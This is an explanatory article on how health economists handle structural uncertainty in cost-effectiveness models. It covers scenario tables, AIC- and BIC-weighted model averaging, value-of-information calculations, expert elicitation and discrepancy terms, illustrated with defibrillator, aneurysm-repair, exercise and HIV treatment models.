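# Structural uncertainty in decision models: what to do when the model itself may be wrong

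## Listing a model's structural choices and running the alternatives

A decision model predicts the costs and effects of each available option so that someone can choose between them. Public health services rely on these models to decide which treatments to fund, because a trial lasts a few years while a treatment may matter for decades. The models need assumptions to cover the years after the trial. Some assumptions are numbers, such as the yearly risk of a heart attack, and uncertainty about their values is called parameter uncertainty. Others concern the model's form, such as which events it includes, how its parts connect, and how it continues a trend past the last observation. Uncertainty about the form is called structural uncertainty, and health economists have done much of the practical work on handling it.

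### One model and its error bars

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator corrects dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) compares the implant with drug treatment for patients at high risk of sudden cardiac death. Its model follows an imaginary patient day by day through eight possible states: alive and out of hospital, in hospital for one of six reasons, or dead. The implant initially costs £23,841 and the drugs £1,566, and each day then adds a cost that depends on the patient's state. Adding up the days gives a lifetime cost and a lifetime benefit for each treatment.

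The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: a year of life weighted by its quality, on a scale where 1 stands for full health and 0 for death. Jackson and colleagues gave life with either treatment a weight of 0.75, so four years of survival count as three QALYs, before a discount of 3.5% a year for benefits that arrive later. To put costs and QALYs on one scale, economists compute the net benefit:

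net benefit = (threshold × QALYs gained) − extra cost

The threshold is the sum the payer will spend to gain one QALY. In the base case, which uses the modellers' main structure, the defibrillator adds 1.89 QALYs and £31,709 in costs. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £37,800, which leaves a net benefit of about £6,100. The device costs £16,763 per QALY gained, which is below the threshold.

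The base case contains 59 unknown numbers, which Jackson and colleagues estimated from UK and Canadian patient records and from earlier trials. To see how far errors in these numbers could shift the result, they used probabilistic sensitivity analysis, running the model many times with inputs drawn anew from probability distributions each time. The defibrillator's probability of being cost-effective, which is the share of runs with a positive net benefit, was 0.67. Its extra cost was between £28,362 and £36,073 in 95% of the runs.

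All these runs share one structure. Haji Ali Afzali, Bojke and Karnon, in *Model structuring for economic evaluations of new health technologies*, write a model as Y = S(P), where P is the inputs, S the structure that links them and Y the output. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies P and holds S fixed. Data from more patients would make the estimates of P more precise and narrow the error bars on Y, but S could be just as wrong as before. Error bars that leave out uncertainty about S can be badly misleading. When Jackson and colleagues tried other structures for the defibrillator model on the same patients, the best-fitting one put the extra cost at £48,921, nearly £13,000 above the top of the base case's interval.

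Results from separate teams can differ in the same way. *The Impact of Structural Uncertainty on Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Frederix, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 models of two drugs for early breast cancer. All 11 used the same clinical trial as their main evidence of effectiveness, but their estimates of the life-years gained varied widely.

### Four places to look

*Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2009) reviews the forms of structural uncertainty and sorts them into four types. These types make a usable checklist for anyone who builds or reads a model.

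The list of structural choices should start with the options being compared, since a model can't identify an option as best unless it includes it. Sharples, Jackson and colleagues give the example of suspected coronary artery disease in *Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Models*. Doctors can use an exercise test, a cardiac MRI scan or an angiogram, and if the modeller leaves out MRI, the analysis can't show whether MRI is the best value, however carefully it covers the other tests. Haji Ali Afzali and colleagues would take this item off the list, because they see the choice of options as part of defining the problem. Strong, in a thesis on uncertainty in health economic models, accepts that the dispute is partly about words, but adds that leaving out the best option wastes resources whatever the mistake is called.

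The next structural choice is which events to include in the model. Haji Ali Afzali and colleagues describe a comparison of eight antidepressants that counted only whether patients responded to treatment. Patients who respond and recover can fall ill again, so this structure probably favors drugs with high response rates, whether or not they do more good over the years. Leaving out detail can also be harmless. When Jackson and colleagues merged two kinds of hospital admission in the defibrillator model, the estimated gain moved from 1.89 to 1.90 QALYs.

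The third type is the choice of statistical method. Modellers have to extend a survival curve beyond the end of the trial, and the standard formulas extend it differently. In one case that Haji Ali Afzali and colleagues cite, a manufacturer's base case used the log-logistic formula, which gave twice the survival gain of the Weibull, an equally standard alternative.

The last type concerns what medicine does not yet know, such as whether a treatment's benefit outlasts the trial. An earlier American analysis of the defibrillator, also cited by Haji Ali Afzali and colleagues, tried two answers. The device costs $44,900 per QALY if patients who have it keep the survival lead they had at the end of the trial, and $91,500 if they then die faster than the other patients and lose that lead. This type is hard to separate from the third here, because the modeller answers a medical question, how long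 the benefit lasts, by drawing a curve.

### Running the alternatives

Scenario analysis is the usual next step. The modeller lists each structural assumption in the base case with the evidence for it, then looks for alternatives that the evidence also allows. Each alternative requires a new version of the model and often new input estimates. The modeller runs every version and puts the results side by side in a table, without weighting them. The most important result is whether the preferred option changes between versions.

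The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on what to fund. In its 2026 methods manual, NICE asks for each scenario to be probabilistic as a rule, so that its row shows parameter uncertainty as well as a central estimate. NICE also accepts deliberately implausible scenarios to show that an uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion. For example, if a procedure's resource use is uncertain but the conclusion holds both with no resource use and with very heavy use, the committee no longer needs to worry about that uncertainty.

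Running alternative structures changes the decision in some models but not in others, and a reader can't tell which from the base case alone. *Characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (Bojke and Claxton, 2005) runs scenarios on four existing models: screening for age-related macular degeneration (a cause of sight loss), screening for oral cancer, glycoprotein antagonists for unstable angina, and clopidogrel for blocked blood vessels. For one group of patients in the macular degeneration model, the cost per QALY ranged from £12,892 to £16,176, so a payer with a threshold of £20,000 would reach the same decision at either end. In another model, changing the structure changed the most cost-effective strategy from strategy 1, at £5,738 per QALY, to strategy 5, at £3,966.

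### Ten versions of the defibrillator model

Jackson and colleagues built nine alternatives to their base case. Three changed which patient characteristics affect which events. Three replaced the base case's way of modelling age with a smooth curve, which was a quadratic, cubic or quartic polynomial. The last three used the same curves and also let the effect of treatment vary with age. The final column of the table gives the probability that the device is cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY.

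| Structure | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Probability cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | £31,709 | 1.89 | £16,763 | 0.67 |
| Three other sets of patient characteristics | £31,488 to £31,600 | 1.89 to 1.92 | £16,478 to £16,711 | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Quadratic in age | £38,889 | 1.32 | £29,454 | 0.13 |
| Cubic in age | £39,056 | 1.17 | £33,384 | 0.07 |
| Quartic in age | £48,921 | 1.29 | £37,984 | 0.06 |
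| Quadratic, treatment effect varies with age | £30,919 | 1.29 | £23,936 | 0.36 |
| Cubic, treatment effect varies with age | £23,064 | 0.48 | £48,199 | 0.15 |
| Quartic, treatment effect varies with age | £13,961 | 0.20 | £70,520 | 0.17 |

The treatment of age matters a great deal because each structure extends mortality into old age differently, while the choice of patient characteristics hardly matters. The base case sorts patients into three bands (under 60, 60 to 70, and over 70) and gives each band a single effect on the risk of death. A patient of 95 therefore runs the same daily risk as an otherwise identical patient of 71. The typical patient enters the model at 63, and the calculation runs until practically everyone has died. Yet the records cover only 3.68 years per patient on average and 7.04 at most, and they contain little about anyone over 80, although about a fifth of these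 patients can expect to live past that age.

The polynomial curves let the risk go on changing after 70. They agree reasonably well with the records and with one another at most patients' ages, but diverge at the oldest ages. With the quartic, the device gains fewer QALYs at a higher cost, and the net benefit at £20,000 falls from about £6,100 to about −£23,000. The probability of cost-effectiveness falls from 0.67 to 0.06.

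The result of 0.06 is not necessarily more accurate than the base case. The quartic model predicted the data best on both measures that Jackson and colleagues used, but they suspect that a small number of deaths past 80 strongly influenced that ranking. A good fit to the years on record is also weak evidence about later years. National mortality tables could not supply the shape of the curve for those later years, because the ratio of the patients' odds of death to the general population's is not constant. Jackson and colleagues thought a constant ratio more likely for deaths from causes other than heart disease, but using it would have required a larger model that separates the causes of death.

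### Uses and limits of the scenario table

A payer who reads the table still has to decide whether to fund the device. Four of the ten structures favour it at £20,000 per QALY, but that count reflects the modellers' choices more than the device, since they varied the patient characteristics three times and could have done so thirty times. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues observed in an earlier report, *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (2006), that common practice leaves the decision maker to judge how credible each structure is. Sharples and colleagues list defibrillator results from £18,800 to £31,300 per QALY and then ask, "Which is most plausible?" Answering that requires weights, from data or from judgement, which scenario analysis does not supply. It also does not estimate the value of further research into the structure.

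The table also includes only the alternatives that the modellers thought of and had the computing time to run. Each version of the defibrillator model took several hours to fit, so Jackson and colleagues picked a few alternatives by judgement. They acknowledge that other models might have fitted better and led to a different conclusion. If all the versions in the table share an error, their results can be close to each other and still be wrong.

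Still, there is a good case for the plain table, because anyone who reads the defibrillator results can see that the funding decision depends on mortality in old age and can take that question to a cardiologist or an actuary. A single combined figure would hide that dependence. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about combining models, suggest separate sensitivity analyses for assumptions about the future that no existing data can test. Haji Ali Afzali and colleagues likewise fall back on scenarios where neither data nor reliable expert opinion can support a probability. Readers also seem to want more scenario analysis. In 2026 *A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders* reported the views of 34 people who deal with the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses the value of drugs. Most found its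 reports clear, but respondents repeatedly asked for stronger scenario analyses and a better explanation of how structural assumptions affect the results.

NICE's official guidance similarly asks for documented reasons behind every structural assumption, and an earlier submission's use of the same structure is not a sufficient reason. NICE expects separate analyses of a representative range of plausible scenarios. For a treatment's effect after the trial, these might include scenarios where the effect stops or fades, lasts as long as the treatment, or persists afterwards. NICE also warns that extrapolation formulas whose variance stays flat or shrinks over time probably understate the uncertainty about later years. Analysts may weight the scenarios, but they must document the weights.

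NICE has also updated the manual to reflect a change in its threshold, and submissions must now report the probability of cost-effectiveness at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. In the defibrillator study's own prices, defibrillators would be cost-effective at both ends of this range under the base case and at neither under the quartic model, so the higher threshold would not resolve the disagreement.

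Other agencies differ mainly in how far they go beyond scenario analysis. When Haji Ali Afzali and colleagues compared national guidelines, Canada's recommended scenario analysis, and France's added model averaging for cases where the scenarios lead to different funding decisions. In Australia's, the preferred approach was to turn a structural assumption into an uncertain input where evidence or expert opinion allowed. ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, has recently addressed the narrower problem of models that use a substitute measure, such as tumour growth, in place of survival. Its task force report, *Methods for evaluation of surrogate endpoints for health technology assessment decision making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and Heeg, 2026), lists scenario analysis alongside probabilistic, threshold and value-of-information methods for dealing with uncertainty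 about the link between the two.

Following the guidelines does not guarantee a sound model. In *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines*, Ortiz-de-Lejarazu Leonardo, Díez Domingo and colleagues (2025) examined seven Spanish studies. They found that the studies broadly complied with the applicable guidance but had serious weaknesses, mostly in the choice of data, such as estimates of vaccine effectiveness from a single flu season. There may soon be a common standard for handling uncertainty. Becaris Publishing reports that the Health Economics Methods Advisory, in a project led by Mark Sculpher, plans to publish recommendations in the first half of 2027.

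## Weighting the alternatives and valuing research into which is right

A scenario table leaves the payer to decide how much each row should count. Model averaging makes that judgement explicit. It gives every candidate model a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the models' predictions in a weighted sum:

averaged prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ

Here y₁ is the prediction of the first candidate, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of candidates. In a probabilistic analysis the same rule applies to whole distributions, so a model with a weight of 0.3 supplies 30% of the simulated runs. The runs then differ both because the inputs are uncertain and because the models make different predictions. An analyst who uses only the best-fitting model in effect gives it a weight of 1.

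### Weights from data

Where the candidates describe the same data, the quality of their fit can supply the weights. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, compare two standard measures, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from the likelihood L, the probability that a fitted model assigns to the data actually observed. Extra parameters can only improve the fit, so both measures add a penalty that depends on p, the number of parameters. In BIC the penalty also depends on n, the sample size:

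AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

Lower values of the criterion are better, and each model's weight is proportional to exp(−criterion/2). Dividing by the sum of these terms over all the candidates makes the weights add up to 1. A model whose criterion is two points higher than another's gets about 37% of the other's weight.

AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates the probability that a model is the true one, if all the candidates were equally likely initially. BIC penalizes each extra parameter more heavily than AIC does in any sample of eight or more, and its penalty grows with the sample size.

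The choice between AIC and BIC weights depends on whether the analyst believes the set of candidate models is closed or open. In a closed set, one candidate is the true process behind the data, and BIC weights will converge on it as data accumulate. In an open set, every candidate is an approximation. AIC weights need not converge on any one model, because a larger model will often predict better with more data. Jackson and colleagues cite simulations in which BIC selected better predictors when the truth consisted of a few large effects, and AIC did when there were also many small effects. Averaged predictions beat those of a single selected model under either measure. Jackson and colleagues recommend AIC for health models because disease and response to treatment are complex. When they averaged the defibrillator models, they also used weights based on predictive ability.

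However, AIC tends to favour more complex models. Averaging by AIC is equivalent to averaging by BIC with higher prior weights on larger models. With 1,000 observations, a model with two parameters has a prior weight of 0.92 and a model with one has 0.08. When two models differ by one effect, the model that includes it always gets a weight of at least 0.27, however little the data support it. Jackson and colleagues defend this by arguing that a study may have been too small to detect the effect.

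Another method, stacking, chooses the weights that make the combined prediction perform best on data held back from the fitting. It does not rely on the idea of a true model. *Stacking Models of Growth* uses stacking to predict countries' progress towards education targets.

No weighting method makes up for a poor choice of candidate models. Jackson and colleagues repeat earlier advice to pick well-supported models that lead to different predictions, since averaging nearly identical models achieves nothing.

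### Eight models of an aneurysm operation

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgeons can repair it with open surgery or by passing a graft up through an artery (endovascular repair). The EVAR1 trial compared the two for an average of three years, and a model extended the comparison over the remaining lives of 74-year-old men. In the base case, endovascular repair costs £3,790 more than open surgery and yields 0.023 fewer QALYs. The probability that it is cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY is 0.011.

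That result depends on three effects. Jackson and colleagues treat whether to include each one in the model as a structural choice. The table gives each effect as a hazard ratio, where 2 means twice the death rate. Leaving an effect out sets its ratio to 1.

| Effect | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Weight on including it, AIC | Weight on including it, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population effect: these patients die of cardiovascular disease more often than the general population | 2.00 (0.83 to 4.83) | 0.55 | 0.09 |
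| Cardiovascular effect: endovascular repair leads to more cardiovascular deaths than open surgery | 3.06 (1.12 to 8.36) | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Aneurysm effect: endovascular repair leads to more aneurysm deaths in the long run | 5.84 (0.70 to 48.50) | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The cardiovascular effect shows how the weights can differ so much. Including it lowers −2 log L by about 4.8. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the extra parameter, so the model with the effect scores 2.785 points better than the model without it and gets a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−2.785/2)), or 0.80. BIC's penalty is the logarithm of the number of patients (1,016), about 6.9, so the model with the effect scores 2.1 points worse and gets a weight of 0.26, even though the effect's confidence interval excludes 1.

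Three yes-or-no choices give eight models. Jackson and colleagues assume the choices are independent, so a model's weight is the product of three numbers from the table. Across the eight models, the probability that endovascular repair is cost-effective at £20,000 runs from 0.011 in the base case to 0.52 with all three effects removed. The weighted average is 0.069 with AIC weights and 0.35 with BIC weights. If the cardiovascular and aneurysm effects always occur together, the AIC-weighted average rises to 0.11.

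At a threshold of £20,000, open surgery is the better choice on average under both sets of weights. At £40,000, the averaged net benefit of endovascular repair is about −£2,250 per patient with AIC weights and +£2,500 with BIC weights, so a payer would reject it using AIC but fund it using BIC. (The published gain of 0.17 QALYs would make the BIC figure £2,690, but the published cost per QALY implies a gain nearer 0.165.)

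### What knowing the structure is worth

Instead of deciding at once, the payer could first commission research into which structure is right. An upper limit on what that research is worth comes from supposing that it gives a certain answer:

value of knowing the structure = (weighted sum of each model's best net benefit) − (net benefit of the option that is best on average)

The first term is the payer's expected net benefit if it learns which structure is right before choosing. The second is its expected net benefit if it chooses now. Net benefit is measured relative to open surgery, which therefore has a net benefit of zero, so the best net benefit in each model is either that of endovascular repair or zero, whichever is higher.

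The calculation below uses only the weights, costs and QALYs published in the aneurysm paper, which does not include the calculation itself. The net benefits are per patient, for endovascular repair.

| Effects left out | AIC weight | BIC weight | Net benefit at £20,000 | Net benefit at £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 0.312 | 0.004 | −£4,250 | −£4,710 |
| Population | 0.260 | 0.041 | −£3,890 | −£3,650 |
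| Cardiovascular | 0.078 | 0.012 | −£2,050 | −£390 |
| Aneurysm | 0.125 | 0.019 | −£2,370 | −£870 |
| Population and cardiovascular | 0.065 | 0.118 | −£2,490 | −£910 |
| Population and aneurysm | 0.104 | 0.192 | −£1,410 | £1,390 |
| Cardiovascular and aneurysm | 0.031 | 0.055 | −£190 | £3,410 |
| All three | 0.026 | 0.559 | £50 | £4,250 |

At the £40,000 threshold with AIC weights, open surgery is best on average, so knowing the right structure helps only if one of the last three models is right and the payer switches to endovascular repair. The weighted gains from those models are about £145, £106 and £110, for a total of about £360 per patient. With BIC weights, endovascular repair is best on average, and knowing the right structure is worth about £300 per patient because it averts losses if one of the first five models is right. Rounding in the published QALYs could change the AIC figure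 by about £30.

At £20,000 the AIC figure is about £1, and even the BIC figure is below £30. Learning which model is right would hardly improve the decision, because open surgery is better in seven of the eight models and the two operations are almost level in the eighth. This is true even though the probability of cost-effectiveness ranges from 0.011 to 0.52 across the models. Large structural uncertainty is worth resolving only when the answer could change the choice and the benefit of changing it would be large enough to matter.

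The same calculation can value research into one effect at a time. Suppose research settled only whether the aneurysm effect exists, for which the trial's evidence was seven deaths. With AIC weights, there is a 29% chance that the effect is absent, and the four models without it have an average net benefit of about £880 at £40,000. If the effect were absent, the payer would switch to endovascular repair, so settling the question is worth about £250 per patient. Settling the cardiovascular effect is worth about £130, and settling the population effect is worth nothing. With BIC weights, the values are about £280 for the aneurysm effect and nothing for the other two. The two sets of weights therefore lead to opposite funding decisions at £40,000, but both make the aneurysm effect the research priority.

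These values are per patient. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) advises multiplying by the number of present and future patients the decision affects. For 10,000 patients, £360 each would come to £3.6 million. A real study would be worth less than that, because it would leave some uncertainty.

Another problem is that the formula treats each weight as the probability that a structure is right. That makes sense for a closed set, but the argument for AIC weights was that none of the candidates is exactly right, and no study can find the true model in a set that lacks it. This objection is stronger for a choice between curve formulas that are all rough approximations than for the aneurysm effects, since longer follow-up could at least show whether each effect is large or negligible.

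### Keeping the structure as a parameter

Bojke and colleagues concluded in their 2009 review that an analysis can inform decisions about structural research only if it puts the uncertainty into the model as a parameter. This replaces a fixed structural choice with an uncertain input. For instance, a modeller unsure whether a drug's benefit lasts can add a yearly rate at which it fades. A rate of zero reproduces the structure in which the benefit persists, and a very high rate the one in which it stops. The modeller can then use the usual formula to calculate the value of learning that rate.

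Given the aneurysm figures, the conclusion seems too strong. It holds when analysts report the average as a single number, because nobody can tell from that number how much of the uncertainty comes from structure. But analysts can also treat the choice of model as an uncertain input that takes a new value in each run. Jackson and colleagues built their averages from 5,000 runs, divided among the models in proportion to their weights, and the calculation needs only a record of which model produced each run. In their 2006 report, Bojke and colleagues themselves called parameterising "analogous to model averaging" on a model's inputs.

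Price, Welton and colleagues, in *Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects*, derived a formula for the value of eliminating all uncertainty in an averaged model. Their example compares four asthma treatments across three trials, where it is unclear which changes in a patient's condition the treatments affect. Models that confined the effect to particular changes had standard errors up to eight or nine times smaller than a model with a separate effect on every change, and their expected loss from a wrong decision was several hundred times smaller. An analyst who used only one of the confined models could easily conclude that no further research was needed.

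The estimated value of information also depends on whether the decision is chosen before or after a scenario is assumed. Stevenson (2009), in *Calculating Expected Value of Information (EVPI) in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty*, analysed group therapy for postnatal depression under nine scenarios, which combined three possible costs with three possible durations of benefit. The value of perfect information was £1 per woman in the base case. Calculating it separately in each scenario and averaging the results gave £8, while keeping the base-case decision in every scenario before averaging gave £92. The £8 is too low because each separate calculation assumes the payer already knows which scenario is true, and so leaves out the cost of not knowing.

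Some structural choices cannot be handled this way. Bojke and Claxton could parameterise only two of their four case studies, and they specifically note that the method fails for added comparators. If a model omits a treatment, none of its existing inputs can represent that treatment's costs and effects. Averaging has a similar problem, because the model that omits the treatment has no net benefit for it. The practical remedy is to add the treatment using whatever estimates are available, however uncertain.

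Researchers from both groups combined their methods in *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011). They first expand the model with parameters that cover all the structural choices. If there are data on a parameter, they average the models with and without it, using weights based on predictive ability. If there are none, they ask experts for a probability distribution for it.

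### When the numbers have to come from experts

The aneurysm study contains a choice of the second kind. In the trial, 5% of patients died within 30 days of open surgery, compared with 8% in routine hospital records. Using the higher figure raises the probability that endovascular repair is cost-effective at £20,000 from 0.011 to 0.147. A better fit to the trial can't settle which figure to use, because the choice depends on which patients are more like those the policy will affect. Jackson and colleagues left this scenario out of their average and said that including it would require expert judgement.

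*Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* (Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel, 2006) applies this method to a model of two drugs for psoriatic arthritis, etanercept and infliximab. Fifteen experts estimated how the disease progresses while patients respond to treatment and while they relapse. They also answered a question whose answer the researchers knew, and some answered much more accurately than others.

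The value of information about the structure depended heavily on how the researchers pooled the experts' answers. It was £12.6 million when each run of the model used one expert's answer at random, £5.5 million with a random-effects meta-analysis and £4 million with a fixed-effect one. Random draws keep all of the experts' disagreement in the model. The fixed-effect method treats the 15 answers as noisy estimates of a single number, so most of the disagreement averages out. The random-effects method allows for some real differences between experts. A statistical test favoured random effects over fixed, but it could not show whether the experts' errors cancel out. If the experts might all share a mistake, or if only a few of them know the answer, the £12.6 million estimate is safer.

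In a later journal article on the exercise, *Eliciting Distributions to Populate Decision Analytic Models*, Bojke, Claxton and colleagues put the value of further research much higher, at £141 million to £634 million. They found that etanercept cost between £29,021 and £39,259 per QALY, close to their £30,000 threshold, so a small change in the evidence could reverse the decision. Research into how well the treatments work in the short term was the most valuable.

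There is little evidence on how best to question experts. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found full agreement on only a few points, such as using five to ten experts and testing the questions beforehand. They recommend choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject, questioning them individually, and asking about quantities they might observe directly.

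NICE's Decision Support Unit issued guidance on structured elicitation for long-term survival in March 2025. Dean, Thackray and Reading looked for its effects in 15 appraisals published before June 2026 (*Has the Introduction of NICE TSD26 Meaningfully Reduced Decision Uncertainty*). Ten reported clinical input on survival, of which three used structured methods and one explicitly followed the guidance. In that appraisal, the outside reviewers accepted three of the company's four survival curves, but the trial data were mature, so the guidance has not yet been tested on a difficult case.

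### Averaging survival curves

Averaging suits survival extrapolation because analysts routinely fit several curves to the same trial. Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2021) tested it in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging*, using simulated data with a known mean survival. They built 12 scenarios from four cancer-drug trials, ran each 10,000 times and fitted eight standard curves. After they discarded curves that missed the true mean by more than 25%, a plain average of the rest had the lowest mean squared error in nine of the 12 scenarios. In one of the hardest scenarios, the plain average came within 10% of the true mean in 69% of runs, compared with 34% for picking a single curve.

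BIC weights usually did worse than equal weights. A five-point difference in BIC gives the better-fitting of two curves 92.4% of the weight, even when the other extrapolates better. The results somewhat overstate how well averaging works, because curves were discarded by comparing them with the truth, which a real analyst can't do. Gallacher and colleagues knew of no NICE appraisal that had used Bayesian model averaging, and they suspected that its apparent complexity put people off.

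Longer trials reduce structural uncertainty but do not remove it. *More Data, More Flexibility* (2026) compares an earlier cancer appraisal with later data from its trial. The original curve underestimated survival in both treatment groups, and the better-fitting curves still diverged in the long term. Extending a trial is therefore worth less than knowing the correct structure for certain.

Recent work has made the computation easier, but judgement is still needed. In *Sticky Manifold Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo for Bayesian Model Averaging*, Shiba, Hardcastle and Kamatani (2026) use a general survival formula that contains four common ones as special cases, and sample from all five in a single run. They applied the method to data from 810 leukaemia patients in a rituximab trial, extrapolating from four years to 30. With equal starting weights and a separate model for each treatment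 group, rituximab is estimated to add 3.63 years of life on average, with a 95% interval from −4.42 to 11.01. The log-normal curve alone gives 2.92 years, with a narrower interval from −1.20 to 6.93.

They then supposed that earlier studies favoured the log-normal curve for the control group, and gave it half of the starting weight for that group. This raised the curve's weight after accounting for the data from 12% to 34%, and reduced the average gain to 2.65 years. Shiba and colleagues note that a difference of about a year could change the funding decision at £35,000 per QALY.

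## Allowing for errors that no listed model captures

Model averaging gives no weight to a structure that nobody listed, so if every candidate model omits the same side effect, the average omits it too. Health economists also almost never observe the total costs and QALYs that their models predict for each option over many years. Data can therefore support weights for parts of a model, such as a survival curve, but can't test the whole model. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, borrowed a different approach from research on computer models. The analyst needs only one model and considers how far it might be from the truth.

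### Adding a term for the gap

The approach adds an uncertain quantity, called a discrepancy term, to the model's output:

truth = model output at the true inputs + discrepancy

*Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (2016) points out that leaving the term out amounts to assuming that the model would be perfect if its inputs were right. Even a crude allowance, such as 10% additional error, is much better than ignoring the gap, according to *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020).

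Engineers can often learn about the gap between a model and reality from measurements. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences between predictions and measurements form a smooth pattern, because otherwise the fitting procedure will distort the inputs to make up for errors in the structure. Strong and colleagues had no measurements of lifetime net benefit, so they had to rely on judgement. They went through the model part by part because it is hard to judge how wrong a whole model might be.

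Their example is a simplified version of a model built to support NICE's guidance on physical activity. It compares prescribing exercise, at about £100 per person, with doing nothing. The model estimates how many people take up exercise, how many keep it up, and how many get coronary heart disease, a stroke or diabetes.

For each equation, Strong and colleagues asked whether correct inputs would give the right answer. The equation for net benefit is true by definition, so it needed no correction term. The equation for the health gain might be wrong, because exercise also affects other diseases and causes injuries. In another equation, the cost of treating a patient with both heart disease and diabetes is the sum of the two separate costs, which could be too high or too low. Strong and colleagues added 48 correction terms. They gave each one a mean of zero, because they thought the error could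 be in either direction, and a standard deviation of about 5% of the quantity it corrected.

| Version of the model | Mean net benefit at £20,000 per QALY | 95% interval | Probability cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 0.77 |
| With 48 discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 0.66 |
| After rebuilding one part | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 0.59 |

To find out which part of the model to rebuild, Strong and colleagues calculated how much the variance in net benefit would fall, on average, if they learned the true value of each term. Eight terms each accounted for about 5% or more of the variance, and all eight concerned the proportions of people in each state of health. These terms matter because the prescription changes those proportions so little. The published inputs imply that it raises the share of people free of all three diseases by only about 0.2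 percentage points, so a small error in either group's share can exceed the difference between the groups. The same terms dominated when they halved or doubled the assumed 5% for different sets of terms, in 81 combinations.

In the base case, about half of the people who take up exercise keep it up for good. In the rebuilt version, about half of those still exercising stop each year, and the full health benefit takes four years to arrive. The mean net benefit fell from £247 to £71.

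The discrepancy terms had identified the right part of the model but did not indicate that the mean would fall. Terms centred on zero widen the range around a model's result and, in a model like this one, leave the mean unchanged. A payer who decides by mean net benefit will therefore make the same choice with or without them. Strong and colleagues could have used a non-zero mean, but they note that this amounts to judging the base case wrong. The width of the new interval also follows directly from their 5%, which they chose informally. They see the method as most useful for finding the parts of a model that need more thought.

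### What a better model is worth

Rebuilding a model takes time and money. In *When is a model good enough?*, Strong and Oakley (2014) estimate the most a rebuild could be worth by applying the value-of-information formula to the discrepancy terms, as if the payer could learn the true value of every term. A real rebuild would usually be worth less because it adds inputs whose values are uncertain, such as the yearly dropout rate in the exercise model. Strong and Oakley therefore treat the result "loosely" as an upper bound. The result also depends on the distributions the analysts chose for the terms, so an error far outside those distributions could make a rebuild worth more.

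Strong worked through the calculation in his thesis, using an old model of HIV treatment that compares zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus lamivudine over 20 years. Patients move between four health states with constant probabilities. The combination costs £11,749 per life year gained, and Strong set the threshold at £12,000 to make the decision close. He then tried three sets of discrepancy terms, each for a different suspected error.

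| Suspected error | Cost per life year with the terms added | Value of learning the terms, per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death rises over time | £11,769 | £7.86 |
| The benefit of the combination fades | £12,409 | £110.21 |
| A patient's earlier history affects what happens next | £11,744 | £699.06 |

If the only concern is a rising risk of death, the simple model is good enough, because learning the true values of its cost inputs would be worth about £200, compared with £7.86 for learning the terms that allow for this error. The effect of a patient's history deserves much more attention. Strong allowed for a wide range of errors in that effect, which hardly change the average but could easily reverse a close decision.

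Strong expected the error to go in one direction, so the terms for a fading benefit had a nonzero mean. These terms pushed the cost per life year above the threshold, which reversed the decision before anyone had rebuilt the model. At a threshold of £30,000 per life year, the decision is almost certain, and learning the value of any of the terms is worth practically nothing.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

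Strong and colleagues did not try to cover coding errors and slips of arithmetic. Such mistakes matter a great deal when a calculation gives a very low probability of a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

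P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster given that the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. Suppose the argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so it would be almost the same if the report had given one in a trillion.

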